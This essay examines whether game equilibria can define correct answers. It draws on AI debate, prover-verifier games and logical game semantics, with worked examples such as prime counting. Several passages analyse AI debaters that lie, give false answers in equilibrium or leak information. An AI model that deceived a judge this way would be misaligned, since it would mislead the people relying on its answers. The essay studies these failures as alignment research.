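# Game equilibria as definitions of correct AI answers

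## What it means to define a correct answer by a game

Under a game definition of correctness, an answer to a question is correct if a player who defends it can win a specified game, however well the opponent plays. Several games from AI safety research could supply such a definition. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for their answers before a human judge. In prover-verifier games, a powerful system, the prover, tries to convince a weaker but trusted one, the verifier. Most of the people who proposed these games wanted to train AI systems with them. But one can also read a game's rules as a definition of "correct" and ask whether the definition is a good one.

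Part of the need for such an account comes from vagueness. "Honest", "helpful" and "correct" all have borderline cases, where competent people who know all the facts could reasonably apply the word or not. One careful reader may consider a summary that leaves out an awkward detail honest while another does not, and no further fact about the summary would settle the disagreement. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, mention the questions of which restaurant to visit and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent doing a quantitative social science research project. The agent faces many decisions with several plausible choices, as well as unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most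 surprising one.

We also need to define correct answers by a game because some answers are definite but too hard for people to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the board game Go as an example. If AlphaZero shows a novice a move, the novice cannot judge it. But another copy of the program can show a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can see which side has the higher score.

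A game can help when the judge cannot answer a question, because it replaces that question with one the judge can answer. It is less clear that a game helps when the question contains a vague term. Two players can argue for a long time about whether a summary is honest without helping the judge settle what "honest" means.

### The general form

Let q be a question, a an answer to it and J a judge, meaning the person, program or rule that decides who has won. A game definition then has this form: a is the correct answer to q if the player defending a has a strategy that wins against every opponent before J. In symbols, with σ for the defender's strategy and τ for the opponent's:

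a is correct for q if and only if ∃σ ∀τ: J(q, a, σ, τ) = "the defender wins"

The order of "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀) matters because the defender needs one plan that beats every opponent, not a different plan for each one. In the shortest case that Irving and colleagues discuss, Alice makes a single statement x and Bob makes a single reply y. Alice wins if she can find an x that the judge accepts whatever y Bob chooses.

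This form of definition does not ensure that exactly one answer passes. If "yes" and "no" are tested in separate games, a gullible judge may let the defenders of both win, and a stubborn judge may let neither win. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as a parameter of the game rather than as a player. The choice of judge then helps determine which answers and arguments are legal, when the debate stops and what each side receives. Changing the judge therefore changes what "correct" means under a game definition, and critics can object that the vagueness has only moved from the word to the description of the judge.

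Winning also determines only whether an answer is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can make only honest, permitted statements and still disclose information through the transcript that would have been better withheld.

Cryptographers already use definitions of this kind. They define a secure encryption scheme by a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance.

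### Defining and training

Using a game to define correctness is different from using it to train a model, and a game can work for one purpose and fail at the other. The rules of Go determine which opening moves are best, and would do so even if no program had ever learned to play. Similarly, a debate game might single out the true answer under best play even if no training method ever finds best play. Irving and colleagues distinguish these questions, and write that training might go in a circle even if all equilibria of debate are honest. Both systems might learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because there are none to point out. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. This would be a serious defect in a training method but not in the definition, which concerns only what happens when everyone plays as well as possible.

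At least as often, something other than the game defines the correct answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal of correctness than the answer alone or a single adviser does. The tests use verifiable tasks, including computer code, so which answers are right doesn't depend on the debate. A game can be very useful in such cases as a low-effort way to find out who is right.

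### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

Suppose the question is whether 91 is composite, meaning that some whole number other than 1 and 91 divides it exactly. Alice defends "yes" by naming a number between 1 and 91 as a divisor. Bob can accept her claim or ask the judge to do the division. Bob wins if he asks and the division leaves a remainder. Otherwise, Alice wins. For now, assume they choose at the same time.

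A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. It may be random, such as "toss a coin to decide between naming 7 and 13". A payoff is the number a player receives at the end, here +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The game is zero-sum, meaning Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so we only need to write down Alice's payoffs. We can list them for just 3, 7 and 13, because every other number she could name gives her the same payoffs as 3.

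| Alice's choice | Bob lets it pass | Bob asks for the division |
|---|---|---|
| Name 7 | +1 | +1 |
| Name 13 | +1 | +1 |
| Name 3 | +1 | −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Alice naming 3 and Bob letting it pass is not an equilibrium, because Bob would gain by asking for the division. Alice naming 3 and Bob asking for the division is not one either, because Alice would gain by switching to 7. The other four cells of the table are equilibria.

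A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Naming 7 is dominant for Alice in this sense, though naming 13 always does equally well. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in their textbook chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, call such a strategy "very weakly" dominant, to distinguish it from strategies that sometimes or always do strictly better than the alternatives.

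In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The follower sees it and responds as well as possible, and the leader takes that response into account when choosing. If Alice leads, she would lose at once by naming 3, so she names 7 or 13. If Bob leads, he loses whatever he does, so he may as well commit to letting every claim pass. Alice can then win by naming 3, which defends a true answer with a false claim. The order of play can therefore change the quality of the arguments even when it doesn't change who wins.

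The choice between these notions also affects how strong a guarantee is. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, honest play is a dominant strategy. If the claim under debate is false, Bob can follow one prescribed procedure and beat Alice with overwhelming probability, whatever she tries. They contrast this with the earlier protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which has a Stackelberg guarantee against a dishonest Alice. Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways.

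Matching Pennies shows how large that gap can be. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match. For each choice Alice can make, Bob has one that beats it, but no single choice of his beats both of hers. The general form of a game definition requires the stronger condition, that a single strategy wins against everything.

### One value, many equilibria

All four equilibria in the table give Alice +1. In any two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give the first player the same payoff, which game theorists call the value of the game.

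To prove that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give Alice the same payoff, let u(x, y) be her payoff when she plays x and Bob plays y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Alice does not gain by switching from x to x′ in the first equilibrium, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Bob does not gain by switching from y′ to y in the second, so Alice does not lose when he does, and u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Therefore u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

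Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, also show that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Any equilibrium strategy of Alice's forms an equilibrium with any of Bob's, so the players don't need to agree beforehand on which equilibrium to play. The value also equals the most Alice can guarantee herself if she has to commit first, possibly to a random strategy, and Bob then picks the response that is worst for her. Shoham and Leyton-Brown state the general result, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1928, and prove it for every finite two-player zero-sum game.

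The game's value can therefore settle whether an answer wins, with the same verdict in every equilibrium. The players' defence of the answer may still vary between equilibria, as with naming 7 and naming 13. The value also need not be a certain win or loss. In Matching Pennies, each player's best plan is to choose at random, and neither can guarantee more than an even chance of winning, so the value is 0. A definition that requires a certain win would support neither side in such a game, and one that accepts a probable win has to specify how probable the win must be.

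The zero-sum condition is essential. Apt and Simon analyse the Ultimatum game in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. One player proposes how to divide 100 units, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Every whole-number division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, and so is both players getting nothing. A game like this cannot define an answer without a rule for choosing among the equilibria.

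### Completeness and soundness

A game is complete if a player can always successfully defend a correct answer, and sound if no player can defend a wrong one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines both properties for a verifier that answers yes-or-no questions. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when the right answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the right answer is "no". The divisor game has both properties. Alice can name a divisor of any composite number. For a prime such as 89 she has none to name, so Bob wins by always asking for the division.

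Both properties compare the game with a standard defined independently of it. Kovařík and Carey first measure how far each answer is from the truth, then call a debate "truth promoting" if every Nash equilibrium leads to answers at distance zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also fix the right answers in advance, and call a protocol successful if every equilibrium leads the debater to answer almost all questions correctly.

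When a game defines "correct", there is no independent standard for checking every answer. If "correct" simply means "wins", the game is complete and sound by definition, so calling it complete and sound is uninformative. These terms become informative on clear cases, where people already agree about the answer. One can check that the game gives the agreed answers there, and then decide whether to trust it on the rest.

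### Why one player can always force a win

In Matching Pennies, neither player can guarantee a win, because each chooses without seeing the other's coin. But if two players take turns and see every earlier move, and the game always ends after finitely many moves with a win for one of them, then exactly one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does.

The argument uses backward induction. We first label each final position with the name of the player who has won there. We then take any unlabeled position whose possible next positions all have labels. If at least one of them has the name of the player whose turn it is, that player can move there, so we give the position that player's name. Otherwise, every move leads to a position from which the opponent can win, so we give it the opponent's name. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position, and the player named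 there can force a win by always moving to a position with their own name on it. Apt and Simon prove the theorem in essentially this way.

If Bob hears Alice's number before he decides, the position after "7" gets Alice's name, since both of Bob's moves lose. The position after "3" gets Bob's name, since he can ask for the division. Alice moves first and can reach a position with her name, so the starting position also gets her name.

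Defining a status by a forced win is as old as game theory. According to *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked in a 1913 paper on chess what it means for a position to be "winning" and whether this can be defined mathematically. He defined it by sequences of moves that let one side win however the other plays. Schwalbe and Walker find no backward induction in the paper, though later authors often credit Zermelo with it. The method seems to have first been used in von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

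Chess also allows draws, so the theorem guarantees only that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Apt and Simon prove this by counting every draw as a loss for White, and then as a loss for Black. A designer who wants a verdict on every question can likewise count draws as losses for one player, which gives that player the burden of proof.

A forced win also doesn't guarantee a true answer. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies a model in which several AI agents know which of two answers is true. They announce their answers in turn and then present evidence to a human, who picks one. Each agent mainly wants the human to pick the answer it gave, but slightly prefers the human to be wrong, and evidence for the truth is slightly more convincing than evidence for the falsehood. By backward induction, all the agents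 give the true answer if their number is even and the false one if it is odd. The side with more agents wins, and the true answer wins an even split. An odd number of agents can't split evenly, so they all give the false answer, which they slightly prefer the human to pick. This is not a two-player zero-sum game, since agents on the same side share the reward, but it shows that whether the agents give the true answer can depend on a detail of the rules unrelated to the question.

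Anyone who offers a game as a definition must therefore say whether best play leads to one answer, and whether that answer is the same in every equilibrium. They must also say what someone needs to know already in order to specify the judge. In the divisor game, the judge must be able to divide and must know that a number with a divisor other than 1 and itself is composite. That is the whole ordinary definition of "composite", so the game only saves the judge from searching for a divisor. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing a human judge of debates to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing", which requires the judge to already have some grasp of "useful" and "true".

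## Games in logic: a sentence is true if its defender can always win

Logicians defined truth by games decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In the early 1930s, Alfred Tarski gave what became the standard definition of truth for formal languages, which works out the truth of a long sentence from the truth of shorter ones. In the late 1950s, Leon Henkin noticed that people can understand some infinitely long sentences even though Tarski's method can't handle them because it would never finish taking them apart. Henkin suggested reading such a sentence as a game in which two people take turns choosing objects. Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the idea to the other logical words, creating what is known as game-theoretical semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, the philosopher C. S. Peirce had already, in an 1898 lecture, explained the difference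 between "every" and "some" by who chooses the object.

### Hintikka's rules

The game needs a sentence and a structure. A structure is a collection of objects, called the domain, together with a complete specification of which atomic sentences are true of them. Atomic sentences, such as "3 is odd", contain none of the words "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Alice starts as the defender of the sentence and Bob as its attacker. The rules replace the sentence step by step with simpler ones:

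- **"A and B":** the attacker chooses one of the two, and the defender has to defend it.
- **"A or B":** the defender chooses which of the two to defend.
- **"Every x is such that A":** the attacker picks an object, and the defender has to defend A for that object.
- **"Some x is such that A":** the defender picks the object.
- **"Not A":** the players exchange roles and continue with A.
- **An atomic sentence:** the game ends. The current defender wins if the sentence is true in the structure, and otherwise the attacker wins.

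The sentence is true in the structure if Alice has a winning strategy, and false if Bob has one. Hintikka justifies the rule for "and" by noting that "A and B" means "every one of these two sentences holds", so the player who chooses for "every" also chooses for "and". He called Alice's role "verifier" and Bob's "falsifier". This verifier is a player, unlike the verifier in prover-verifier games, who is the judge.

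### A worked example

Let the domain be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and take the sentence "for every x there is some y such that x + y is a multiple of 3". Bob picks x, then Alice sees his choice and picks y. The table lists the winner of each possible play.

| Bob's x | Alice picks 1 | Alice picks 2 | Alice picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Alice | Bob |
| 2 | Alice | Bob | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Bob | Alice |

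A strategy for Alice is a function f that gives her reply to each x. There are 27 such functions, and exactly one of them always wins: f(1) = 2, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 3. One is enough, so the sentence is true. Written out, the condition for its truth is

∃f ∀x: x + f(x) is a multiple of 3

which has the general form of a game definition, with f as the defender's strategy. Logicians call f a Skolem function.

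If we reverse the quantifiers, the sentence becomes "there is some y such that for every x, x + y is a multiple of 3". Now Alice has to pick first. Bob can always win by answering 1 with 1, 2 with 2, and 3 with 1, so this sentence is false. Its negation is true because the "not" makes Bob the defender, so he has to pick y, and Alice can beat him with the same replies.

Alice can also lose a play of the original game, for example by answering 1 with 1, even though the sentence is true. We therefore can't infer from the winner of a single play whether the sentence is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) stresses. Truth depends only on which functions exist, so nobody has to play. Hodges (2010), in *Four paradigms for logical games*, makes the same point about a related game for comparing two structures. Someone who wants to prove that the structures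 agree looks for a winning strategy instead of playing the game.

### Agreement with Tarski

Under Tarski's definition, which has no players, the same sentence is true if for every object a in the domain there is an object b such that "a + b is a multiple of 3" is true. A first-order sentence is one built from atomic sentences with the five logical words, where "every" and "some" range over the objects in the domain. It is a theorem that for any first-order sentence and any structure, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true in Tarski's sense.

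The proof starts from atomic sentences and works up to longer ones. The steps for "or" and "some" are easy, since Alice can choose a true option if there is one. The step for "not" uses backward induction, which shows that one player can always force a win in a finite game where both see every move. Alice can therefore win as the attacker of A exactly when the defender of A can't force a win. For "every", suppose A is true of each object. Alice then has at least one winning strategy for each object Bob might pick. She selects one for each object in advance and plays the one for the object he picks.

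If the domain is infinite, Alice may need to select from infinitely many sets of strategies with no rule for selecting. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that a function making all these selections exists. Given the other usual axioms, the claim that the two definitions always agree is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and games traces this to the definition of a strategy, which must prescribe exactly one move in each position. A looser notion of strategy, which may allow several moves in a position, fits Tarski's definition more naturally. Hintikka insisted on the strict notion and held that it justifies the axiom.

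Completeness and soundness are substantive results for this game because Tarski's definition provides an independent standard for every sentence. But that makes it less clear what the game adds. *Dialetheism, Game Theoretic Semantics, and Paraconsistent Team Semantics* (2012) treats the game definition and Tarski's as different ways of generating the same notion of truth. If so, any argument for accepting one is also an argument for accepting the other, and choosing between them is at most a matter of convenience or preference.

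In *The Strategic Balance of Games in Logic*, Väänänen (2022) suggests that the whole game can be taken as the meaning of the sentence in the structure. This meaning includes more than whether the sentence is true or false, since two true sentences can have very different games. Väänänen also translates strategies in this game into strategies in games that define consistency and the similarity of structures, without going through Tarski's definition, but still considers set theory arguably the best way to represent these games in complicated proofs.

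### Dialogues without a structure

Around 1960, Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz began to develop games that look similar but define validity, which is truth in every structure. These dialogues don't specify a structure. A proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it, with a fixed form of challenge and defence for each logical word. To challenge "A and B", a player asks for either A or B, and the other player has to state it. To challenge "if A then B", a player states A, and the other has to state B. A player who has no permitted move on their turn loses. One rule applies only to the proponent, who may state an atomic sentence only if the opponent has already stated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes this rule as one of the main differences from Hintikka's games.

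Suppose the thesis is "if p and q, then p". The opponent challenges it by stating "p and q". The proponent may not state p yet, so he asks for the first half. The opponent has to state p, the proponent repeats it, and the opponent has no move left. The proponent can win this way whatever p and q mean. The thesis "p, and if p then p" is true in any structure where p is true, so Alice can win Hintikka's game for it there. But in the dialogue, the proponent loses when the opponent asks for p, because nobody has stated it.

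A rule about when players may answer can change which sentences the proponent can always defend, even if the rules for "or" and "not" stay the same. The thesis "p or not p" is an example. When the opponent asks which half the proponent will defend, he can't state p, because the opponent hasn't stated it yet, so he states "not p". The opponent challenges this by stating p. Under the stricter version of the rules, a player may answer only the latest unanswered challenge. "Not p" has no defence, so the proponent loses. A looser version lets him return to the earlier challenge and answer it again. He can now state p, because the opponent has done so, and he wins. The stricter version yields intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept "p or not p" as a general law, and the looser one yields classical logic.

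### Sentences with no winner

In Hintikka's original game, both players see every move. In 1989, Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced independence-friendly logic, in which a sentence can require a player to choose without using certain earlier moves. The standard example is

(∀x)(∃y/∀x) x = y

in a domain with two objects, 0 and 1. The slash means that Alice has to choose y independently of Bob's choice of x, and she wins if the two match. This is Matching Pennies with numbers in place of coins.

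Neither player has a winning strategy, so the sentence is neither true nor false. If the slash were removed, Alice could win by copying Bob's choice, and the sentence would be true.

The law that every sentence or its negation is true also fails. In the game for "S or not S", where S is the example, Alice has to choose one half, and she can't force a win with either. The law does hold for a second kind of "not", where "not S" means that Alice has no winning strategy in the game for S. This "not" has no rule of play, because it describes the whole game rather than a move in it.

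Neither player in the example can guarantee a win, and the only reason is the limit on what the players know. The sentence contains no vague word, and anyone who knows the domain knows every relevant fact, so it is not a borderline case. Some logicians give such sentences a truth value by letting the players choose at random and using the value of the game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the example has the value 1/2. In a domain of n objects the value is 1/n, because Alice can do no better than pick each object with equal probability.

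The result can also depend on what a player may remember. Consider "for every x there is some z, and some y chosen independently of x, such that x = y". Although the condition x = y doesn't mention z, Alice can set z equal to x and then copy z when she chooses y. In Wilfrid Hodges's version of the logic, players may use their own earlier moves, so the sentence is true. In Hintikka's version, strategies may depend only on the other player's moves, so Alice has no winning strategy.

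### What the structure has to settle

Each play of Hintikka's game ends with an atomic sentence, and the structure determines whether that sentence is true. The game therefore explains the truth of complex sentences in terms of the truth of atomic ones. Someone who doesn't know what "multiple of 3" means can't learn it from the worked example. Tarski's definition has the same limitation, since it also takes the basic terms of the language as given.

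It matters more for a word like "honest". In the game for "every summary in this file is honest", Bob picks a summary and the game ends. Alice wins exactly when the structure counts that summary as honest. If the summary is a borderline case, whoever specified the structure, not the players, has already decided whether it is honest.

Lorenzen and Lorenz's dialogues need no structure, but in the standard version players can't ask for a reason for an atomic sentence. Critics, including Hintikka, have objected that such dialogues are too formal and have no real content. A later version, Immanent Reasoning, lets players ask for these reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dialogical logic, a player who states that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal can offer a passport as the reason. This requires some prior agreement between the players about what a passport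 proves.

### Why winning should have anything to do with truth

Hodges has raised a more basic problem. Games seem to explain logical ideas because the players have aims. But Alice's aim of winning explains something only if we know what she achieves by winning. There should be a realistic story in which someone is trying to do something intelligible, and succeeding is the same as winning the game. Hodges calls this the Dawkins question, after a similar question the biologist Richard Dawkins asked about games in evolutionary theory.

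Hintikka's answer drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from activities, which for "every" and "some" are seeking and finding. The defender looks for an object, and the attacker is a hostile Nature that can't be relied on to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and games rejects this account because Nature's motives are irrelevant and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. Hintikka also held that asserting a sentence makes a claim about what can and can't happen in its game. This view is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to play or want anything. But the claim that Alice can find a y for whatever x Bob picks is very close to what "for every x there is some y" already means.

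In *The games of logic and the games of inquiry*, Hintikka presses the critics' complaint that definitions like Tarski's don't explain what makes them definitions of *truth*. He presents the semantic games as a way to characterise truth by the activities of verifying and falsifying.

Another reply is to treat a winning strategy as a kind of proof. In the worked example, anyone who has the function f and checks three sums has shown that the sentence is true. This connects winning with truth without giving Nature any motives. But for an infinite domain, the "proof" may be an infinite object that nobody could write down.

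Lorenzen claimed that dialogues could justify logic itself. Hodges objects that some of the rules exist only to give the proponent a winning strategy for the right sentences. The opponent's supposed attacks can even help the proponent, since asking for one half of "A and B" spares the proponent from proving both. In a paired exchange, Hodges and Erik Krabbe disagree about how much this matters. Hodges concludes that games provide useful metaphors and representations but no real conceptual analysis. Krabbe defends dialogues as a model of how to criticise a position from within, and considers rational discussion plausibly more fundamental than proof. Other defenders describe the dialogues as games of giving and asking for reasons, which gives the opponent an understandable role but ties winning to having reasons rather than directly to truth.

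Hodges's complaint about Lorenzen's rules also partly applies to Hintikka's. If we changed the rule for "every" so that the defender picked the object, Alice could win the game for "every number is even" in the domain 1, 2 and 3 by picking 2. The new game would be just as well defined, and one player could still always force a win. We reject it because we already know that one even number doesn't make all the numbers even. In Hintikka's game, the sentences whose defender can always win are the true ones because Hintikka fitted the rules to what "every" already meant.

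## AI debate: the answer that survives every counterargument

In AI debate, a judge takes the place of Hintikka's structure, and the players can say what they like instead of following one rule for each logical word. Irving and colleagues describe the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
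4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they don't expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and of Alaska after Alice's reply.

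If Alice had answered "Bali" with "no, Hawaii", she would have lost, since Bali was enough to refute Alaska. She has to defend the answer she started with. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one: Alice wins only if she names a place that Bob can't improve on. (Kovařík and Carey's model covers questions where several answers are equally good.)

### What should hold at equilibrium

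The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If it is true, they write, one can hope that in all Nash equilibria "both agents try to tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible". The rules of the game don't imply this, because it depends on how the judge decides. If a judge always preferred the longer statement, for example, the best strategy would be to make long statements.

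Debaters with good intentions could still give a false answer. In a variant of Sornwanee's model, the agents slightly prefer the human to get the right answer, but the false answer is slightly easier to support. With two agents, both give the false answer. If only one told the truth, that agent would lose, because a split vote would go to the false answer, which has better-looking evidence.

Even with a perfect judge, we can't assume that everything said in an equilibrium debate is true. Suppose the debaters speak in turn, and Alice has given the right answer and can refute every objection. Bob loses whatever he says, so he does no worse by lying. Rohin Shah describes this kind of equilibrium in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on why debate might work. In his description, the first player is honest, and the second does whatever offers some chance of success. Alice's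 answer still wins, so the game can still be used to define the correct answer.

The problem is more serious if, whatever one debater says, the other has a reply that convinces the judge. Then true and false statements are equally open to attack, and whoever speaks last wins. Shah argues that no way of scoring such debates by the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium, since nothing in the game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. But if a dishonest debater always runs out of convincing replies to honest arguments before the debate reaches its limit, honesty wins and is the only equilibrium. Whether the game selects true answers therefore depends on which bad arguments the judge would still accept after hearing the best reply.

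### From checking answers to judging debates

To study what debate can do in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can decide alone make up the class P.

If Alice may make one statement to H, the game covers the class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have an easily checked proof. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Searching all groups of 300 would take far too long, but if Alice names a group, H only has to check its 44,850 pairs.

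Each further statement adds a quantifier:

| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x₀: H(q, x₀) accepts | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x₀ ∀x₁: H(q, x₀, x₁) accepts | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, …) accepts | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, …) accepts | PSPACE |

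PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that best play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem.

Their proof is short because a textbook theorem gives every PSPACE problem a formula of the kind in the last row, and they only have to read that formula as a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why such formulas exist. A computer with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many possible states, so if it answers "yes", it does so within 2ᵐ steps, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. Alice claims that it does and names its state halfway through.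 Bob picks the half of the computation that he disputes, and Alice names the state halfway through that half. After m rounds they are disputing a single step, which H can check. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, so Bob can keep picking a false half until only a single false step is left.

Debates of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by going through the possible plays one at a time and reusing its memory. Nobody has proved that the classes in the table differ, though most researchers believe they do. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026. If P equaled PSPACE, the judge could solve all these problems without debaters.

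### Counting the primes below 100

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge checks that Alice's two counts add up to her previous total each time, and at the end tests whether the remaining number is prime.

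| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 and 11 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 and 5 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 and 3 | 87–99 |
| 87–99 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 93–99 |
| 93–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 93–95 |
| 93–95 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 93 |

Alice now has to claim that 93 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 31, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but one of her counts would still have been false, because if a total is wrong and two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong. If she had said 25 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

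The number of splits grows very slowly with the size of the range. There are more than 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, but a debate about how many of them are prime takes only 100 splits and one test. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of for counting the primes takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps for this range.

The judge accepts without checking that there are 15 primes below 50, because Bob could have disputed the figure and didn't. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls this strange behaviour for a human judge, who has to assume that at least one debater is honest and believe claims about huge computations until someone challenges them. That assumption is risky in any single debate, but it does no harm in a definition, which requires Alice to beat every possible Bob, including one who would have disputed the 15.

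Bob also has to know which half is wrong, so he needs the true counts. The theorem allows both players unlimited computing power, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to later work on debaters with limited power.

The method can fail when an answer is wrong as a whole but has no wrong part. Suppose the question asks for a typical result of 100 coin tosses, and Alice reports 100 heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob has no false step to point to, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues raise this problem for simulations that involve chance. Bob can sometimes object to the whole answer, as he could here by pointing out the share of heads, but they doubt that such an objection always exists. They leave open whether these questions have a natural debate protocol.

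### How little the judge has to read

In the example, the judge checked six sums and one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how little a judge needs to read in general. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three bits of what Alice wrote: the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

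The method also works on the judge of a longer debate. Alice writes out the judge's computation on the transcript, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. If the judge runs in polynomial time, the number of bits that must be read is at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems debate can decide with this few bits read are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some extra fixed information for each length of question.

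Cross-examination takes an estimated 20 bits for a question of a million bits, the least possible for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question. The constant still matters. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, where n is the length of the question in bits, cross-examination takes about 43 bits.

Computer scientists studied judges with very little time long before anyone proposed AI debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, imagine a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the voter chooses at random which bits to hear and accepts a small risk of error, a constant number of bits is enough, however long the question is. This doesn't conflict with the newer result, because reading the question doesn't count toward that number.

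These results reduce how much the judge has to read, but not how much someone has to specify in advance. In cross-examination, the judge must know the type of every gate and how the gates are connected. Someone can write down such a circuit for the prime counts, but nobody can write one for "honest summary".

### A judge chosen to fit the problem

The theorem about PSPACE starts from an already defined problem and shows that a judge exists for it, whereas a game definition has to start from the judge.

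*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge valid if, for every question, there is exactly one answer that the first debater can force the judge to accept. Each valid judge therefore determines one function from questions to answers, though many different judges may determine the same function. A judge who counted the primes below 100 one by one would determine the same answer as the judge in the example. The paper also remarks that debaters who knew the judge could work out the correct answers from that knowledge alone, given enough computing power.

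A single mistake by the judge can change the winning answer. Suppose the judge mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime, as many people do, but is right about every other number. Alice can defend 26 by adding one to the true count of every range that contains 91. If Bob follows the extra prime down to 91, the judge agrees with Alice. If she gives the correct answer, 25, she loses, because Bob can lead her to 91 and she has to say that it isn't prime. The game still has exactly one winning answer, but that answer is wrong. We can call it wrong only because "prime" has a definition that doesn't depend on the game.

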